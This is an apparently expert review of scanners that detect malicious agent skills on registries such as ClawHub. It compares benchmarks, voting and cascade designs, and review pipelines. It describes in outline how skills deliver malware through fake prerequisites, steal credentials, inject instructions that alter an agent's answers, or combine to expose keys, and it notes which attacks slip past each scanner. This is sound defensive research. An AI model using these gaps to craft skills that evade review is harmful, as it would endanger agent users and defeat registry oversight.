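In the wild set, 609 of the 703 skills deliver malware, usually through a fake prerequisite. VirusTotal's result in the table is calculated from the percentages Guo and colleagues report. The row for other behaviours is the total minus the other rows.

| Behaviour | Wild skills | VirusTotal recall | Skills caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
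| Malware delivery | 609 | 99.3% | 605 |
| Credential theft | 33 | 9.1% | 3 |
| Data theft | 18 | 16.7% | 3 |
| Gaining extra system privileges | 15 | 6.7% | 1 |
| Other behaviours | 28 | 21% | 6 |
| Total | 703 | 87.9% | 618 |

VirusTotal caught 618 skills, 605 of which delivered malware. It caught only 13 of the 94 wild skills with other behaviours, or about 14%.

VirusTotal may not be good at detecting malware delivery in general. Its recall on this behaviour is 73.3% in what appears to be the full benchmark, which adds 220 generated examples to the wild skills. The 605 wild skills it caught account for almost all of that recall, so it must have caught almost none of the generated examples. It seems to recognise the files and addresses of known campaigns rather than the behaviour itself. Two accounts published 81% of the wild skills, so a few signatures could cover a large part of the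 set.

Snyk's recall also rose on the wild set, from 28.7% to 77.2%. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* lists suspicious downloads as a category of critical finding, including password-protected archives and releases from unfamiliar users. The fake prerequisite in google-workspace fits this category because it is a password-protected archive hosted on GitHub.

AI-Infra-Guard's recall fell from 86.6% to 74.0%. Guo and colleagues suggest that its language model has little to analyse when a skill consists of a short description and the name of a fake package. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Cisco's scanner used the same language model and caught 98.2% of the wild skills.

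However, the ranking changes less than Guo and colleagues claim. They write that Cisco's LLM mode and VirusTotal lead on the wild set, but their own results by behaviour show that Sentry's scanner caught at least 648 of the 703 skills (92%), so VirusTotal can be third at best. That is still a large rise from its rank on the full benchmark, where it was ninth of the 12 skill-scanner configurations.

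The wild result is useful for judging whether a scanner would have caught the campaigns of early 2026, but it is a poor guide to how well the scanner will work if attackers change their methods. If the four behaviours named in the table were equally common, VirusTotal's recall would be 33%, compared with 78% for AI-Infra-Guard, 88% for Cisco's LLM mode and 91% for Sentry's scanner.

### Weak points in the benchmark

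Sentry's scanner was the strongest skill scanner, with 98.4% recall on the whole benchmark. It caught 97.6% of language-based attacks, about two percentage points below its rate for payload attacks. Its main weakness is false alarms. The paper's results do not support the claim in Guo and colleagues' abstract that the strongest scanner catches 98.4% of payload attacks but "collapses" on prompt injection. That description fits AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner better.

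The labels for language-based attacks depend mainly on an LLM judge, which could make the detectors' recall look higher than it would be on a wider range of these attacks. The judge may have rejected some attacks because they were too subtle for it to detect, and those it accepted because the agent had refused them are presumably among the easier ones to detect.

The judge ran on GPT-5.4-mini, the same model that AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's LLM mode used. If the model misses certain attacks, those attacks are less likely to appear in the test. This would favour the two scanners, which would tend to miss the same attacks, so the shared model cannot explain why they did worse than Sentry's scanner.

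The benign skills are popular ones that had passed ClawHub's screening. That screening blocks any skill that VirusTotal rates malicious, so the benign set probably excludes some skills that VirusTotal would have wrongly flagged.

VirusTotal flagged only 4 of the 4,000 benign skills, or 0.1%. In Koc and colleagues' data, it flagged 4.4% of the skills that ClawHub's own review rated clean. The two figures are not fully comparable, since popular skills may differ from the rest and Koc and colleagues counted suspicious ratings as positives. If 1% of a registry's skills were malicious and a scanner had VirusTotal's 21.6% recall, about 69% of the skills it flagged would be malicious at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but only about 5% at a rate of 4.4%.

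The test may overstate the other scanners' false alarms. Guo and colleagues do not report checking the benign skills by hand, so some of Sentry's 937 false alarms could be real threats that ClawHub missed.

A later audit, *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), compared the text of skills from several public collections and found that 514 of MalSkillBench's 3,944 malicious skills were exact duplicates of others in the benchmark. The copies seem to be concentrated in the wild set. About 597 of MalSkillBench's skills contain only 90 distinct texts, which also appear in another collection of real malware, so these skills are very unlikely to be generated. The 703 wild skills may therefore contain fewer than 200 distinct texts, and the evidence for VirusTotal's 87.9% is much less varied than the number of skills suggests.

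Wang and colleagues also found leftovers from the construction process in 904 of MalSkillBench's distinct malicious texts, about a quarter of them. Some contain a line marking where the original skill begins or ends. An LLM-based scanner could treat such a line as a sign of tampering, which would make the attack easier to detect than a real one. Wang and colleagues found that removing the leftovers made little difference to the simple text classifiers they trained, but they did not test the effect on LLM-based scanners.

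### Tests on skills from unseen sources

A detector trained on one collection may learn how its makers write skills rather than what makes a skill malicious. Wang and colleagues built MaliciousSkillBench, released in August 2026, partly to test for this. It combines 11 public collections and removes duplicates and skills with contradictory labels, leaving 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills. Nearly half of the malicious skills come from MalSkillBench. Wang and colleagues took no benign skills from it because they do not accept a clean scan or a registry listing as enough evidence that a skill is harmless.

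Their best classifier classifies a skill by the words and word pairs in its SKILL.md. When they split the skills at random, so that training and test skills came from the same collections, it caught 96% of the malicious skills and flagged 9% of the benign ones. They then retrained it without three of the collections and tested it only on those three. It still caught 96% of the malicious skills, but it flagged 62% of the benign ones.

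For example, the classifier cleared a benign skill for the website builder Wix after training on other skills from the same collection. Trained without that collection, it flagged the skill as malicious, apparently because it had learned to treat an unfamiliar style as a warning sign.

The size of this effect is uncertain because the three collections are uneven. One had 728 malicious skills and no benign ones. Another had 455 benign skills and 21 malicious ones, and accounted for most of the false alarms. About 80% of the training skills were malicious, which may have made the classifier flag too many skills. When Wang and colleagues used equal numbers of malicious and benign skills, the false-positive rate on the unseen collections fell to 43%, still far above the 6% when the skills were divided at random.

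They also tested three existing scanners, giving each one only the text of SKILL.md:

| Scanner | Recall, all skills | False-positive rate, all skills | Recall, three unseen collections | False-positive rate, three unseen collections |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cisco, static | 6.4% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillFortify | 56.6% | 45.1% | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| SkillSpector, without LLM | 3.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

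SkillFortify did much better on its own test skills than on other people's. On the artificial set that accompanies it, which is one of the three unseen collections, it caught 87 of 90 malicious skills and flagged none of the 90 benign ones. On the other two, it caught 125 of 749 malicious skills and flagged 272 of 455 benign ones. This confirms the earlier suspicion that its perfect record on artificial benign skills would not carry over to more realistic ones.

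Like the scanners in MalSkillBench, SkillFortify was better at finding theft than manipulation. It caught 81.5% of the skills labelled as seeking access to credentials, but only 25.8% of those that tamper with data or answers.

SkillSpector's recall of 3.3% is a poor guide to how well it works in normal use, because Wang and colleagues switched off its language model, withheld the scripts and counted only a "do not install" result as a detection. SkillSpector's scoring makes that result hard to reach from SKILL.md alone. When "caution" results also counted as detections, recall rose to 15.1%.

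Settings also explain much of the difference in results for Cisco's static scanner. It caught 35.6% of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench, but at most about 14% of those in the MalSkillBench portion of MaliciousSkillBench. The 14% assumes that every skill it caught in MaliciousSkillBench came from that portion. The skills are largely the same, but Wang and colleagues withheld the scripts and counted only findings of high or critical severity.

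The results differ even more on the wild skills. Guo and colleagues report that the recall of Cisco's static scanner fell to between 15% and 23% on this set. Ji and colleagues tested the static scanner on 622 of the same 703 skills and report a recall of 98.6%. The 81 skills they left out are too few to explain the gap, so the two teams probably used different versions of the scanner or different rules for what counts as a detection.

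Wang and colleagues did not test Sentry's scanner, AI-Infra-Guard or Cisco's LLM mode, so it is unknown whether the scanners with the highest recall on MalSkillBench would do as well on skills from other collections.

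## Combining detectors by vote and by joint reasoning

A registry that runs several scanners has to combine their results into one decision, most simply by a vote. If one detector misses language-based attacks and another misses payload attacks, few attacks should escape both. Koc and colleagues found that most flagged skills on ClawHub were flagged by only one scanner, and this disagreement makes combining scanners look promising. But a vote uses only each detector's final answer. The alternative is to give the evidence behind those answers to a single system that analyses it together.

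### The arithmetic of a vote

An "either" rule flags a skill if at least one of two detectors flags it. A "both" rule flags it only if the two agree. Suppose the detectors have recalls r₁ and r₂ and false-positive rates f₁ and f₂. Suppose also that they are independent, meaning that one detector's result on a malicious skill says nothing about the other's result on it, and likewise for benign skills. Then:

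| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Either | 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) | 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) |
| Both | r₁ × r₂ | f₁ × f₂ |

Two of the tools that Guo and colleagues borrowed from other fields make a useful example. MalGuard, a classifier trained to recognise malicious PyPI packages, caught 15.1% of the malicious skills in their benchmark and flagged 4 of the 4,000 benign ones (0.10%). Llama Guard 3 caught 12.9% and flagged 6 (0.15%). If the two were independent, the "either" rule would give

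recall = 1 − (0.849 × 0.871) = 0.261

false-positive rate = 1 − (0.9990 × 0.9985) = 0.0025

and the "both" rule would give

recall = 0.151 × 0.129 = 0.019

false-positive rate = 0.0010 × 0.0015 = 0.0000015

The "either" rule would still miss about three-quarters of the malicious skills. The "both" rule would catch only about one in 50, though it would almost never raise a false alarm.

Real detectors are rarely independent. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of payload and language-based attacks, and one detector catches all the payload attacks while another catches all the language-based ones. Each has a recall of 50%, so the formula predicts 75% for the "either" rule, but the rule would catch every attack. This is the best case for voting. Detectors that all catch the same obvious attacks do worse than the formula predicts.

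Regardless of how the detections overlap, an "either" rule can never catch more than r₁ + r₂, and a "both" rule can never catch more than the weaker detector does alone. With an "either" rule, MalGuard and Llama Guard 3 could therefore catch at most 28.0% of the malicious skills, even if they never caught the same one.

Adding detectors to a majority vote helps only if the detectors are good. With three independent detectors that each have 80% recall, a majority vote catches 90% of attacks. If each has 30% recall, it catches only 22%. Du, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth*, concluded that majority voting is useless when every detector misses at least half of the malware, however many detectors vote. They assumed that detectors are independent and that each is equally likely to miss any malicious file, but acknowledged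 that the second assumption may fail for detectors that are better at some types of malware than others.

The voting rule can also matter more than the choice of scanners. In *Context Matters*, an "at least one" rule marks 19.29% of the skills on Skills.sh as malicious. Among the 27,111 skills that all five scanners analysed, a majority rule would mark 741 (2.7%) and a unanimous rule would mark 33 (0.1%).

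### Pairing package scanners with prompt filters

Guo and colleagues combined each of their five scanners for software packages with each of their six defences for language models. The table shows some of the results. SAP-DT is another classifier for malicious packages, and NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's toolkit for filtering a language model's inputs and outputs.

| Pair | Rule | Recall | False-positive rate |
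|---|---|---:|---:|
| SAP-DT and DataSentinel | Either | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| OSSGadget and NeMo Guardrails | Either | 99.2% | 96.4% |
| OSSGadget or SAP-DT, with NeMo Guardrails | Both | 94–96% | 80–84% |
| Strictest pairs, including MalGuard and Llama Guard 3 | Both | 2.8–5.0% | 0% or close to it |

The "either" rule reached full recall but flagged nearly every benign skill, because it keeps every member's false alarms. *Beyond F1* (2026) reports the same problem with scanners for AI model files. One scanner flagged all 70 malicious families of files and 60 of the 65 benign ones, and adding two more scanners changed neither number.

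The strictest "both" pairs had very low recall, from 2.8% to 5.0%, but this was still above the 1.9% expected if MalGuard and Llama Guard 3 made detections independently. The two tools therefore caught the same skills more often than chance would explain, whereas specialists in different attacks would be expected to overlap less often than chance.

### Whether the votes lost information or the tools were weak

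Guo and colleagues argue that voting fails because the evidence of an attack is in how a skill's code, instructions and advertised task relate to each other. A package scanner and a prompt filter each return a verdict without checking this relationship, and no rule for combining the verdicts can recover that information.

The argument is sound for some mixed attacks. In the report-formatting skill from earlier, one detector could reasonably clear the instructions and another the script. Those two verdicts would not show whether the parts together form an attack.

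However, the pairings do not show that this is why voting failed, because the tools were too weak for any pairing to succeed. Five of the 11 tools caught at least 96% of the malicious skills, but each of them flagged at least 87% of the benign ones. The other six each caught 36.2% or less. It follows that:

- An "either" pair that includes one of the five oversensitive tools must flag at least 87% of benign skills. Without one, the pair can catch at most 62.4% of malicious skills.
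- A "both" pair that includes one of the six low-recall tools can catch at most 36.2% of malicious skills. A pair of oversensitive tools must flag at least 76.6% of benign skills.

These limits come only from the single-tool results, so they would hold even if every attack in the benchmark were entirely in the code or entirely in the instructions. The language-model defences also received each skill's instructions and scripts together, but were not designed to compare them.

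Guo and colleagues also ran a test that was more favourable to voting. They took a strong skill scanner, either Sentry's full mode or AI-Infra-Guard, and added one package scanner and one language-model defence. They judged the results mainly by F1, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Sentry's scanner has a precision of 80.5% and a recall of 98.4%, which gives an F1 of 88.6%. F1 depends on how common malicious skills are, because precision does. On this benchmark, where about half the skills are malicious, a detector that flagged every skill would have an F1 of 66%.

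Guo and colleagues report the best-scoring pair of added tools for each voting rule. Adding a pair to Sentry and flagging a skill if any of the three tools flagged it lowered F1 from 88.6% to 88.5%. Keeping AI-Infra-Guard's positives only if at least one added tool agreed raised its F1 from 85.6% to 85.9%. Those figures imply that this second rule removed roughly 50 of AI-Infra-Guard's 620 false alarms and lost about 16 correct detections.

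This test does not decide between the two explanations, since the borrowed tools would add little under both. Sentry's scanner had missed only 64 malicious skills, so an "either" rule could catch few more. A better test would combine detectors that are strong individually. If Sentry's scanner and AI-Infra-Guard both had to flag a skill, recall would be between 85.0% and 86.6%, however their detections overlapped. The false-positive rate could not exceed AI-Infra-Guard's 15.5%, and would be 3.6% if their false alarms were independent. The true rate is probably higher than 3.6%, because language-model scanners tend to flag the same kinds of benign skill, such as those that install helper programs or request tokens. Guo and colleagues do not report results for this pair.

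A registry could use a strict vote to choose which skills to review first, a benefit that F1 doesn't capture. Requiring all three tools to agree lowered recall to about 36%, but it also lowered the false-positive rate to between 1.2% and 1.6%. On a registry where 1% of skills are malicious, about one in five flagged skills would then be malicious, compared with about one in 25 for Sentry's scanner alone. The registry would still need another way to find the attacks that the vote misses.

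### Giving all the evidence to one reasoning system

The framework that Truong-Le and colleagues built to reduce false alarms keeps the evidence that a vote throws away. It has three layers.

The static layer searches the skill with 58,674 regex and YARA rules. It gives each match a low, medium or high severity and passes the matches on without adding them up.

The sandbox layer has an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 use the skill for up to five minutes. The agent's instructions tell it to skip harmful actions and record what it skipped and why. A program then looks for dangerous patterns in the records and gives each pattern a base score of 40, 70 or 100. It multiplies that score by a factor for the quality of the evidence, such as 1.00 for behaviour that the sandbox observed and 0.70 for an instruction that appears in the skill's files but did not run. The combined score is

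S = min(100, e + 0.1 × (sum of the other pattern scores) + B)

where e is the highest pattern score and B is a bonus of up to 15 points for independent pieces of evidence. If one pattern scores 70, another scores 40 and the bonus is 5, the total is 70 + 4 + 5 = 79. The threshold for malicious behaviour is 35.

The reasoning layer is a group of language models. A planner reads the evidence and assigns questions to several smaller models, which can also consult a database of security reports. An evaluator then compares their answers with the skill's stated purpose and gives a verdict, citing the lines or records that support it. If the evidence is unclear, the planner can start another round, with a limit of three rounds.

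To measure what each kind of evidence adds, Truong-Le and colleagues ran the same reasoning layer four times on their 140 test skills, 80 of them malicious:

| Evidence supplied | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Benign skills flagged (of 60) | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skill text only | 54 | 21 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Text and static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
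| Text and sandbox evidence | 63 | 5 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Text, static findings and sandbox evidence | 68 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

### How extra evidence halved recall

Adding a detector to an "either" vote can never lower recall, but adding evidence to a reasoning system can, because the evidence may lead it to clear a malicious skill. With static findings added to the text, the system flagged 31 skills instead of 75, raising 18 fewer false alarms but catching 26 fewer attacks.

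Truong-Le and colleagues call the result conservative but do not explain its cause. One plausible cause is that the static rules match many ordinary operations and, under the evaluator's instructions, a sensitive operation alone does not prove malice. Given a long list of weak alerts, the evaluator may have dismissed real attacks along with harmless code. The planner also uses lines flagged by the static rules as starting points, which could lead it to overlook a malicious sentence in SKILL.md that no rule matches.

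The median reasoning time fell from 320 seconds with the text alone to 95 seconds with static findings, which is consistent with a narrower investigation. But sandbox evidence reduced it to 89 seconds while recall rose, so a shorter investigation does not in itself lower recall. Recall probably depends more on what the evidence leads the models to examine.

Static findings did help when the system also had sandbox evidence, adding five correct detections without losing any or raising new false alarms. The sandbox records may have helped the evaluator tell which alerts mattered. However, five skills are limited evidence that static findings help. Even if they made no real difference, five changed results would all go the same way about one time in 16.

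### What the framework's results leave open

The sandbox evidence produced the largest gain, but some of that gain may come from a second reading of the skill's text by a different, probably stronger, language model, rather than from observing behaviour. The agent in the sandbox reads the skill's instructions and decides which ones are too dangerous to follow. A clearly dangerous instruction that it blocks scores at least 85, far above the threshold. Truong-Le and colleagues did not test whether the agent's model would have done as well by reading the skills without running them.

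It is also unclear how much the reasoning layer contributed once the sandbox had produced a score. The reported reason for the verdict on one malicious skill, evm-blockchain-monitor, is that its sandbox score of 100 exceeded the threshold of 35. A simple rule comparing the score with the threshold would have reached the same verdict. That rule would have done better on the benign skill research-lookup, which had a sandbox score of 27.5. The report on research-lookup describes its installation command as harmless, but also lists the command as remote code execution and gives the skill a final score of 92 out of 100.

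Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the framework with simpler ways of merging the same evidence. The results therefore support collecting sandbox evidence more strongly than they support having a group of language models interpret it.

The comparison with Cisco's scanner has a similar limitation. The full framework caught as many malicious skills as Cisco's LLM mode and raised 5 false alarms to Cisco's 40. But Cisco's scanner ran on Qwen3:8B, while the framework used the much larger Qwen3.5 122B for planning and evaluation and Claude Opus 4.8 in the sandbox, so some or all of the difference could come from the models.

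The test was also small. The researchers ran the sandbox and the reasoning layer only once per skill in each configuration, so they could not measure how much verdicts varied between runs. Even if the error rates held on a registry where 1% of skills were malicious, only about 9 in every 100 flagged skills would be malicious.

### Linking code and instructions in a graph

*MalSkills* presents a detector that explicitly represents how a skill's parts relate. The paper's example is a skill advertised as diagnosing connection problems. SKILL.md contains instructions for the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files. A configuration file specifies an upload address and a command that copies the user's Amazon cloud keys into the bundle. A script then sends the bundle to that address. Viewed alone, each file could belong to an ordinary support tool.

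The detector analyses such a skill in three stages:

1. It extracts sensitive operations, such as reading a file or sending data. A parser with 2,665 rules handles code in ten programming languages, and a language model looks for operations that the rules miss, including those described only in English.
2. It builds a graph that connects each operation to the file it comes from, the objects it acts on and the data that passes between them. In the example, a chain of links runs from the key file through the bundle to the outgoing message.
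3. It compares the graph with known attack patterns, then gives a language model a summary of the relevant part and asks for a judgment.

The researchers tested the detector on 100 malicious and 100 popular benign skills, a separate set from Guo and colleagues' benchmark. It caught 92 of the malicious skills and flagged 5 of the benign ones, for an F1 of 0.93. Cisco's scanner, running on the same language model, caught 93 but flagged 22 benign skills, for an F1 of 0.88. Because both used the same model, this is better evidence for the detector's design than Truong-Le and colleagues' comparison with Cisco. The detector's performance still depends heavily on the model. With each of four other models, its F1 was between 0.76 and 0.87, below the 0.88 Cisco's scanner achieved with the original model.

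The researchers also removed parts of the detector one at a time:

| Version | Malicious skills caught (of 100) | Benign skills flagged (of 100) | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full detector | 92 | 5 | 0.93 |
| No parser rules for extraction | 27 | 0 | 0.43 |
| No language model for extraction | 91 | 5 | 0.93 |
| No known attack patterns | 92 | 5 | 0.93 |
| No language model for judgment | 82 | 49 | 0.71 |

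Nearly all of the detector's performance came from the parser's rules and the language model's final judgment. Without that judgment, the detector flagged about half of the benign skills, because known patterns can show that a skill downloads and runs a program but not whether the program is legitimate. The experiment did not test a version that kept the extracted operations but removed the links between them, so it does not show how much the graph itself contributes.

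The detector's accuracy also varied between registries. It flagged 620 skills in the wild. The researchers confirmed 230 of the 252 on ClawHub as malicious (91%), but only 25 of the 97 on a registry called Skills Directory (26%). About 90% of the confirmed skills stole data. The researchers found that the detector mainly misses attacks with less explicit signs, such as documentation that persuades users to download something from another site. Many of the fake prerequisites on ClawHub work similarly.

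### Checking pooled findings against their source

*Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) tests joint reasoning more directly, by comparing results from its own scanner with and without a step that validates the detectors' pooled findings. Those findings come from pattern rules, from tracing how inputs reach sensitive operations, and from a language model's review of the instructions. The validation step compares each finding with the part of the skill that is supposed to support it. Validation reduced the combined detectors' false-positive rate from 33.5% to 4.6%, and recall with validation was 96.0%.

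On a balanced sample of 1,000 skills from Guo and colleagues' benchmark, the scanner had an F1 of 0.947 and a precision of 98.7%, which implies a recall of about 91%. Sentry's scanner had a lower F1, 0.886, on the whole benchmark, but Gandhi and colleagues did not run it on their sample.

Some dangers arise only when an agent uses several skills together. For example, one skill might back up a user's keys to a shared folder, and another might upload recent files from that folder when it prepares a support request. Neither skill is malicious, but someone who can influence the agent could have it run one after the other and expose the keys. On a benchmark of such combinations, fixed rules found 146 of 267 risky sets of skills (54.7%) without a false alarm. Adding connections proposed by a language model raised recall to 99.2%, with a false-positive rate of 7.0%. Validation reduced that rate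 to 2.4%, but it also dismissed, on average, about ten of the risky sets the scanner had found, which lowered recall to 95.4%.

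## Routing findings to the right detector

Joint reasoning works best with several kinds of evidence, but collecting all of it for every skill is slow and can be expensive. In tests by Yang and colleagues, three of the four static scanners took four seconds or less per skill, while scanners that used a language model took between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes. The model calls cost an estimated $0.0004 to $0.55 per skill. Routing reduces this work by deciding which detector examines which part of a skill and where each finding goes next. However, a detector can't catch an attack in a file that routing doesn't send to it.

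### Three ways to divide the work

Routing by part sends scripts to code analysis and instructions to an LLM judge, so each detector gets material it can analyse. SkillSpector's LLM mode instead divides the work by type of threat. According to Yang and colleagues, its language model is instructed to look for certain kinds of attack and not to report patterns assigned to the static rules. Across tests with three models, this mode missed malicious skills 454 times. In 134 of these cases, neither the rules nor the model detected the attack, which the researchers attribute to gaps between what each was assigned to catch.

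Routing by finding uses the type of alert to choose the next check. A credential alert might go to a sandbox run with decoy keys, and a purpose mismatch might go to a human reviewer. This concentrates effort on suspicious skills, but a skill that triggers no alert gets no further examination. The later check can also discard a correct alert. In 324 of AI-Infra-Guard's 412 misses, the scanner had found the attack and then dropped it during its own review.

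A cascade runs cheap checks first and uses their results to choose which skills get the expensive ones. In their search for malicious skills, Liu and colleagues used patterns to choose skills for the sandbox, then used sandbox warnings to choose skills for human review. *SkillGate* (2026) describes a cascade for coding agents that clears every file that has no pattern match. For the other files, its language model receives only the text around each match. Both steps save money, but the excerpt may omit the description that the model needs to detect a purpose mismatch.

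### ClawHub's review pipeline

Koc and colleagues describe four steps at ClawHub: Scan, Evaluate, Skill Card and Sign. The first three are in use, while signing is only a proposal.

In the pipeline that OpenClaw announced in June 2026, ClawHub's static analysis, VirusTotal and SkillSpector scan each new version of a skill that a developer publishes. ClawScan then evaluates the skill, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex to weigh the scanner reports together with the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history. SkillSpector's findings appear as advisories and don't block a skill automatically. One skill had 173 of them, but ClawScan rated it suspicious rather than malicious.

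The Skill Card shows users who published the skill, what it can do, what ClawScan found and where the skill came from. ClawHub verifies these details instead of relying on the publisher's description.

A cryptographic signature would let a user's computer detect later changes to a skill's files. NVIDIA is experimenting with signatures that cover every file and subfolder in its own skills. A signature can show that a skill hasn't changed since its review, but a malicious skill that passed the review would have a valid signature too.

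The list of scanners has changed since June. One version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* adds AI-Infra-Guard and describes VirusTotal as "telemetry" that does not replace ClawScan's analysis. An apparently newer version no longer lists VirusTotal. ClawHub may still use it, but losing it could matter because VirusTotal flagged most of the skills with malicious verdicts in Koc and colleagues' data.

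The newer page also describes a cautious routing rule. One version of AI-Infra-Guard can't inspect a certain type of compiled file, so ClawHub rejects skills that contain such files until Tencent fixes the problem. Treating an uninspected file as clean would leave a gap in the review.

ClawHub's design is closer to running every detector on every skill than to routing, but it does route the results. The audit status indicates how the user should respond, from "pass" through "review" and "warn" to "malicious", and a separate risk level indicates how much power the skill has. A legitimate publishing tool can therefore receive "review" and "medium" without being accused of malice. For some severe findings, OpenClaw can place the publisher or the listing on hold, which may hide the skill until someone reviews the problem.

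Researchers can run a similar review themselves with OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), an open-source program that runs the scanners they choose and then a judge. The judge receives the skill as well as the scanner reports, so it can find an attack that every scanner missed.

### SkillSieve's three layers

In *SkillSieve*, Hou and Yang (2026) built and tested a cascade that applies rules first, then a structured LLM analysis, then a panel of models.

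Layer 1 combines about 60 pattern rules with syntax trees, metadata checks and simple statistics about SKILL.md, such as the number of web addresses in it. It gives each skill a score from 0 to 1. A skill that scores below 0.3 counts as safe, and no later layer examines it.

In Layer 2, a language model receives the full skill and answers four questions in parallel. Each answer is a risk score from 0 to 1, and the layer combines them as

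R = 0.35*a* + 0.25*b* + 0.25*c* + 0.15*d*

where *a* measures whether the instructions fit the stated purpose, *b* whether the skill needs its permissions, *c* whether it conceals anything, and *d* whether its files are consistent with each other. A skill reaches Layer 3 if R is at least 0.4.

With these weights, no single answer can send a skill to Layer 3. The maximum score for inconsistency between files adds only 0.15, so a mixed attack must also look suspicious in some other way. Hou and Yang suggest using the highest of the four scores instead, though they propose this to reduce false alarms.

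Layer 3 of SkillSieve is a panel of three models from different companies. If they disagree, each model receives the others' evidence and votes again. The panel clears a skill only if all three models classify it as safe. If two classify it as safe and one as malicious, SkillSieve treats the skill as malicious and sends it to a human.

The researchers tested SkillSieve on 390 ClawHub skills that people had reviewed, 55 of them malicious:

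| Layers used | Malicious skills flagged (of 55) | Benign skills flagged (of 335) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Layer 1 | 55 | 106 | 100% | 34.2% |
| Layers 1 and 2 | 55 | 28 | 100% | 66.3% |
| All three | 52 | 5 | 94.5% | 91.2% |

The panel removed 23 false alarms but also wrongly cleared three malicious skills. Under its voting rule, all three models must have called each of those skills safe, so using models from different companies didn't stop them from making the same mistake. The rule for split votes caught one malicious skill, grok-scraper, that a simple majority would have cleared.

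Layer 1's recall could be lower on other skills than the 100% it achieved on the 55 in this test. Hou and Yang chose the threshold of 0.3 after finding that the lowest-scoring malicious skill in the test scored 0.35, which guaranteed perfect recall. Many of the test skills also share authors, so the set is less varied than its size suggests.

SkillSieve also caught all 100 disguised skills in a separate test, but every one carried a credential-theft payload, so the test shows little about attacks that only change an agent's answers.

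On the full ClawHub archive of 49,592 skills, Layer 1 took 31 minutes on a $440 computer and sent 6,871 skills (13.9%) to the language models. It could not parse another 1,623. Hou and Yang estimate an average cost of $0.006 per skill for the whole cascade. They did not check the archive's skills by hand, so nobody knows how many malicious skills Layer 1 cleared.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

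The expected cost per skill of a three-stage cascade is

E = c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the costs of examining one skill at each stage, and p₂ and p₃ are the shares of all skills that reach the second and third stages. Hou and Yang use p₃ for the share of second-stage skills that reach the third stage, so their formula looks different but gives the same result.

SkillSieve's first layer costs almost nothing to run. The later layers cost about $0.04 for each skill that reaches them, so

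E ≈ 0 + 0.14 × $0.04 = $0.0056

Hou and Yang compare this with about $0.01 per skill for a single language model that reads everything. The cascade is cheaper only if Layer 1 forwards fewer than a quarter of the skills, because 0.25 × $0.04 = $0.01. In the 390-skill test, Layer 1 forwarded 41%, which would cost about $0.017 per skill. It forwarded 27% of 52 packages for the workplace platform Feishu, where the two approaches would cost about the same.

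Recall depends on all the stages. If each stage can clear a skill for good, then

R = r₁ × r₂ × r₃

where r₁ is the recall of the first stage, and r₂ and r₃ are the shares of the malicious skills reaching each later stage that it flags. None of these can exceed 1, so R cannot exceed r₁.

Guo and colleagues measured 35.6% recall and a 9.6% false-positive rate for Cisco's static scanner. If a registry uses that scanner as its first filter, even a perfect second stage can't raise the whole system's recall above 35.6%, or above 18.7% for language-based attacks.

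The saving could still look impressive. If 1% of skills were malicious, the filter would send on

(0.01 × 0.356) + (0.99 × 0.096) = 9.9%

of all skills. The most expensive judge in Yang and colleagues' test, AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4, would cost about $37,300 for the 67,453 skills in the ClawHub snapshot, and the filter would reduce this to about $3,700. But the cheapest, Cisco's scanner with the model Qwen3.6, would cost only about $27 to run on every skill. It caught 95.1% of the malicious skills in that test, though it also flagged 17.8% of the benign ones. Saving most of $27 would hardly justify missing nearly two-thirds of the attacks.

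A cheap language model can be a poor first filter too. *SkillMutator* (2026) tested models on 76 attacks that combine language and code. GPT-4o-mini caught 23.7% of them and GPT-5.4 caught 86.8%. If GPT-5.4 examined only the skills that GPT-4o-mini flagged, the pair could catch at most 23.7% of the attacks.

A detector that is unsuitable for clearing skills may still be useful for blocking them early. Yang and colleagues found that ClawHub's own static rules gave a malicious verdict to 7.4% of malicious skills and none of 591 benign ones. Recall could not exceed 7.4% if every other skill were cleared, but blocking the skills rated malicious and sending the rest on for further checks would save some work without reducing recall.

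Hou and Yang tested a similar shortcut, in which a trained classifier marks some skills as malicious before they reach the language models. This reduced the number sent to the models from 161 to 109. Recall stayed at 94.5%, but there were two more false alarms. They rejected a matching shortcut for benign skills because it missed attacks by authors not in the training data.

A registry can also send a random sample of cleared skills through the full review. Checking 5% of them would raise the 35.6% limit only to about 39%, but would help the registry estimate how many attacks its filter misses.

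### A routing table

The table below shows how a registry could match findings to detectors, given their strengths and weaknesses in the tests so far. Nobody has tested this routing as a complete system.

| Type of finding | First detector | Evidence that would confirm it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with known malware | Hash lookup or antivirus engines | An exact match, or several engines that identify the same malware family | The registry, through an automatic block that the publisher can appeal |
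| Script that reads credentials and sends data out | Taint tracking | A sandbox run in which a decoy key reaches an address unrelated to its issuer | The registry's judge, or a human if the address is unfamiliar |
| Instruction to install an outside program | LLM judge and a reputation check | Analysis of the program, or proof that its source imitates a real supplier | A human reviewer |
| Instruction that doesn't serve the stated purpose | LLM judge with access to the description | The exact passage, and a harmful change in the agent's behaviour when it uses the skill | A human reviewer |
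| Hidden text | Pattern rules | A readable copy that contains a harmful instruction | The registry's judge |
| MCP tool description that requests unnecessary data | LLM judge | Server code or recorded requests that show the data leaving | Whoever manages the agent's tools |
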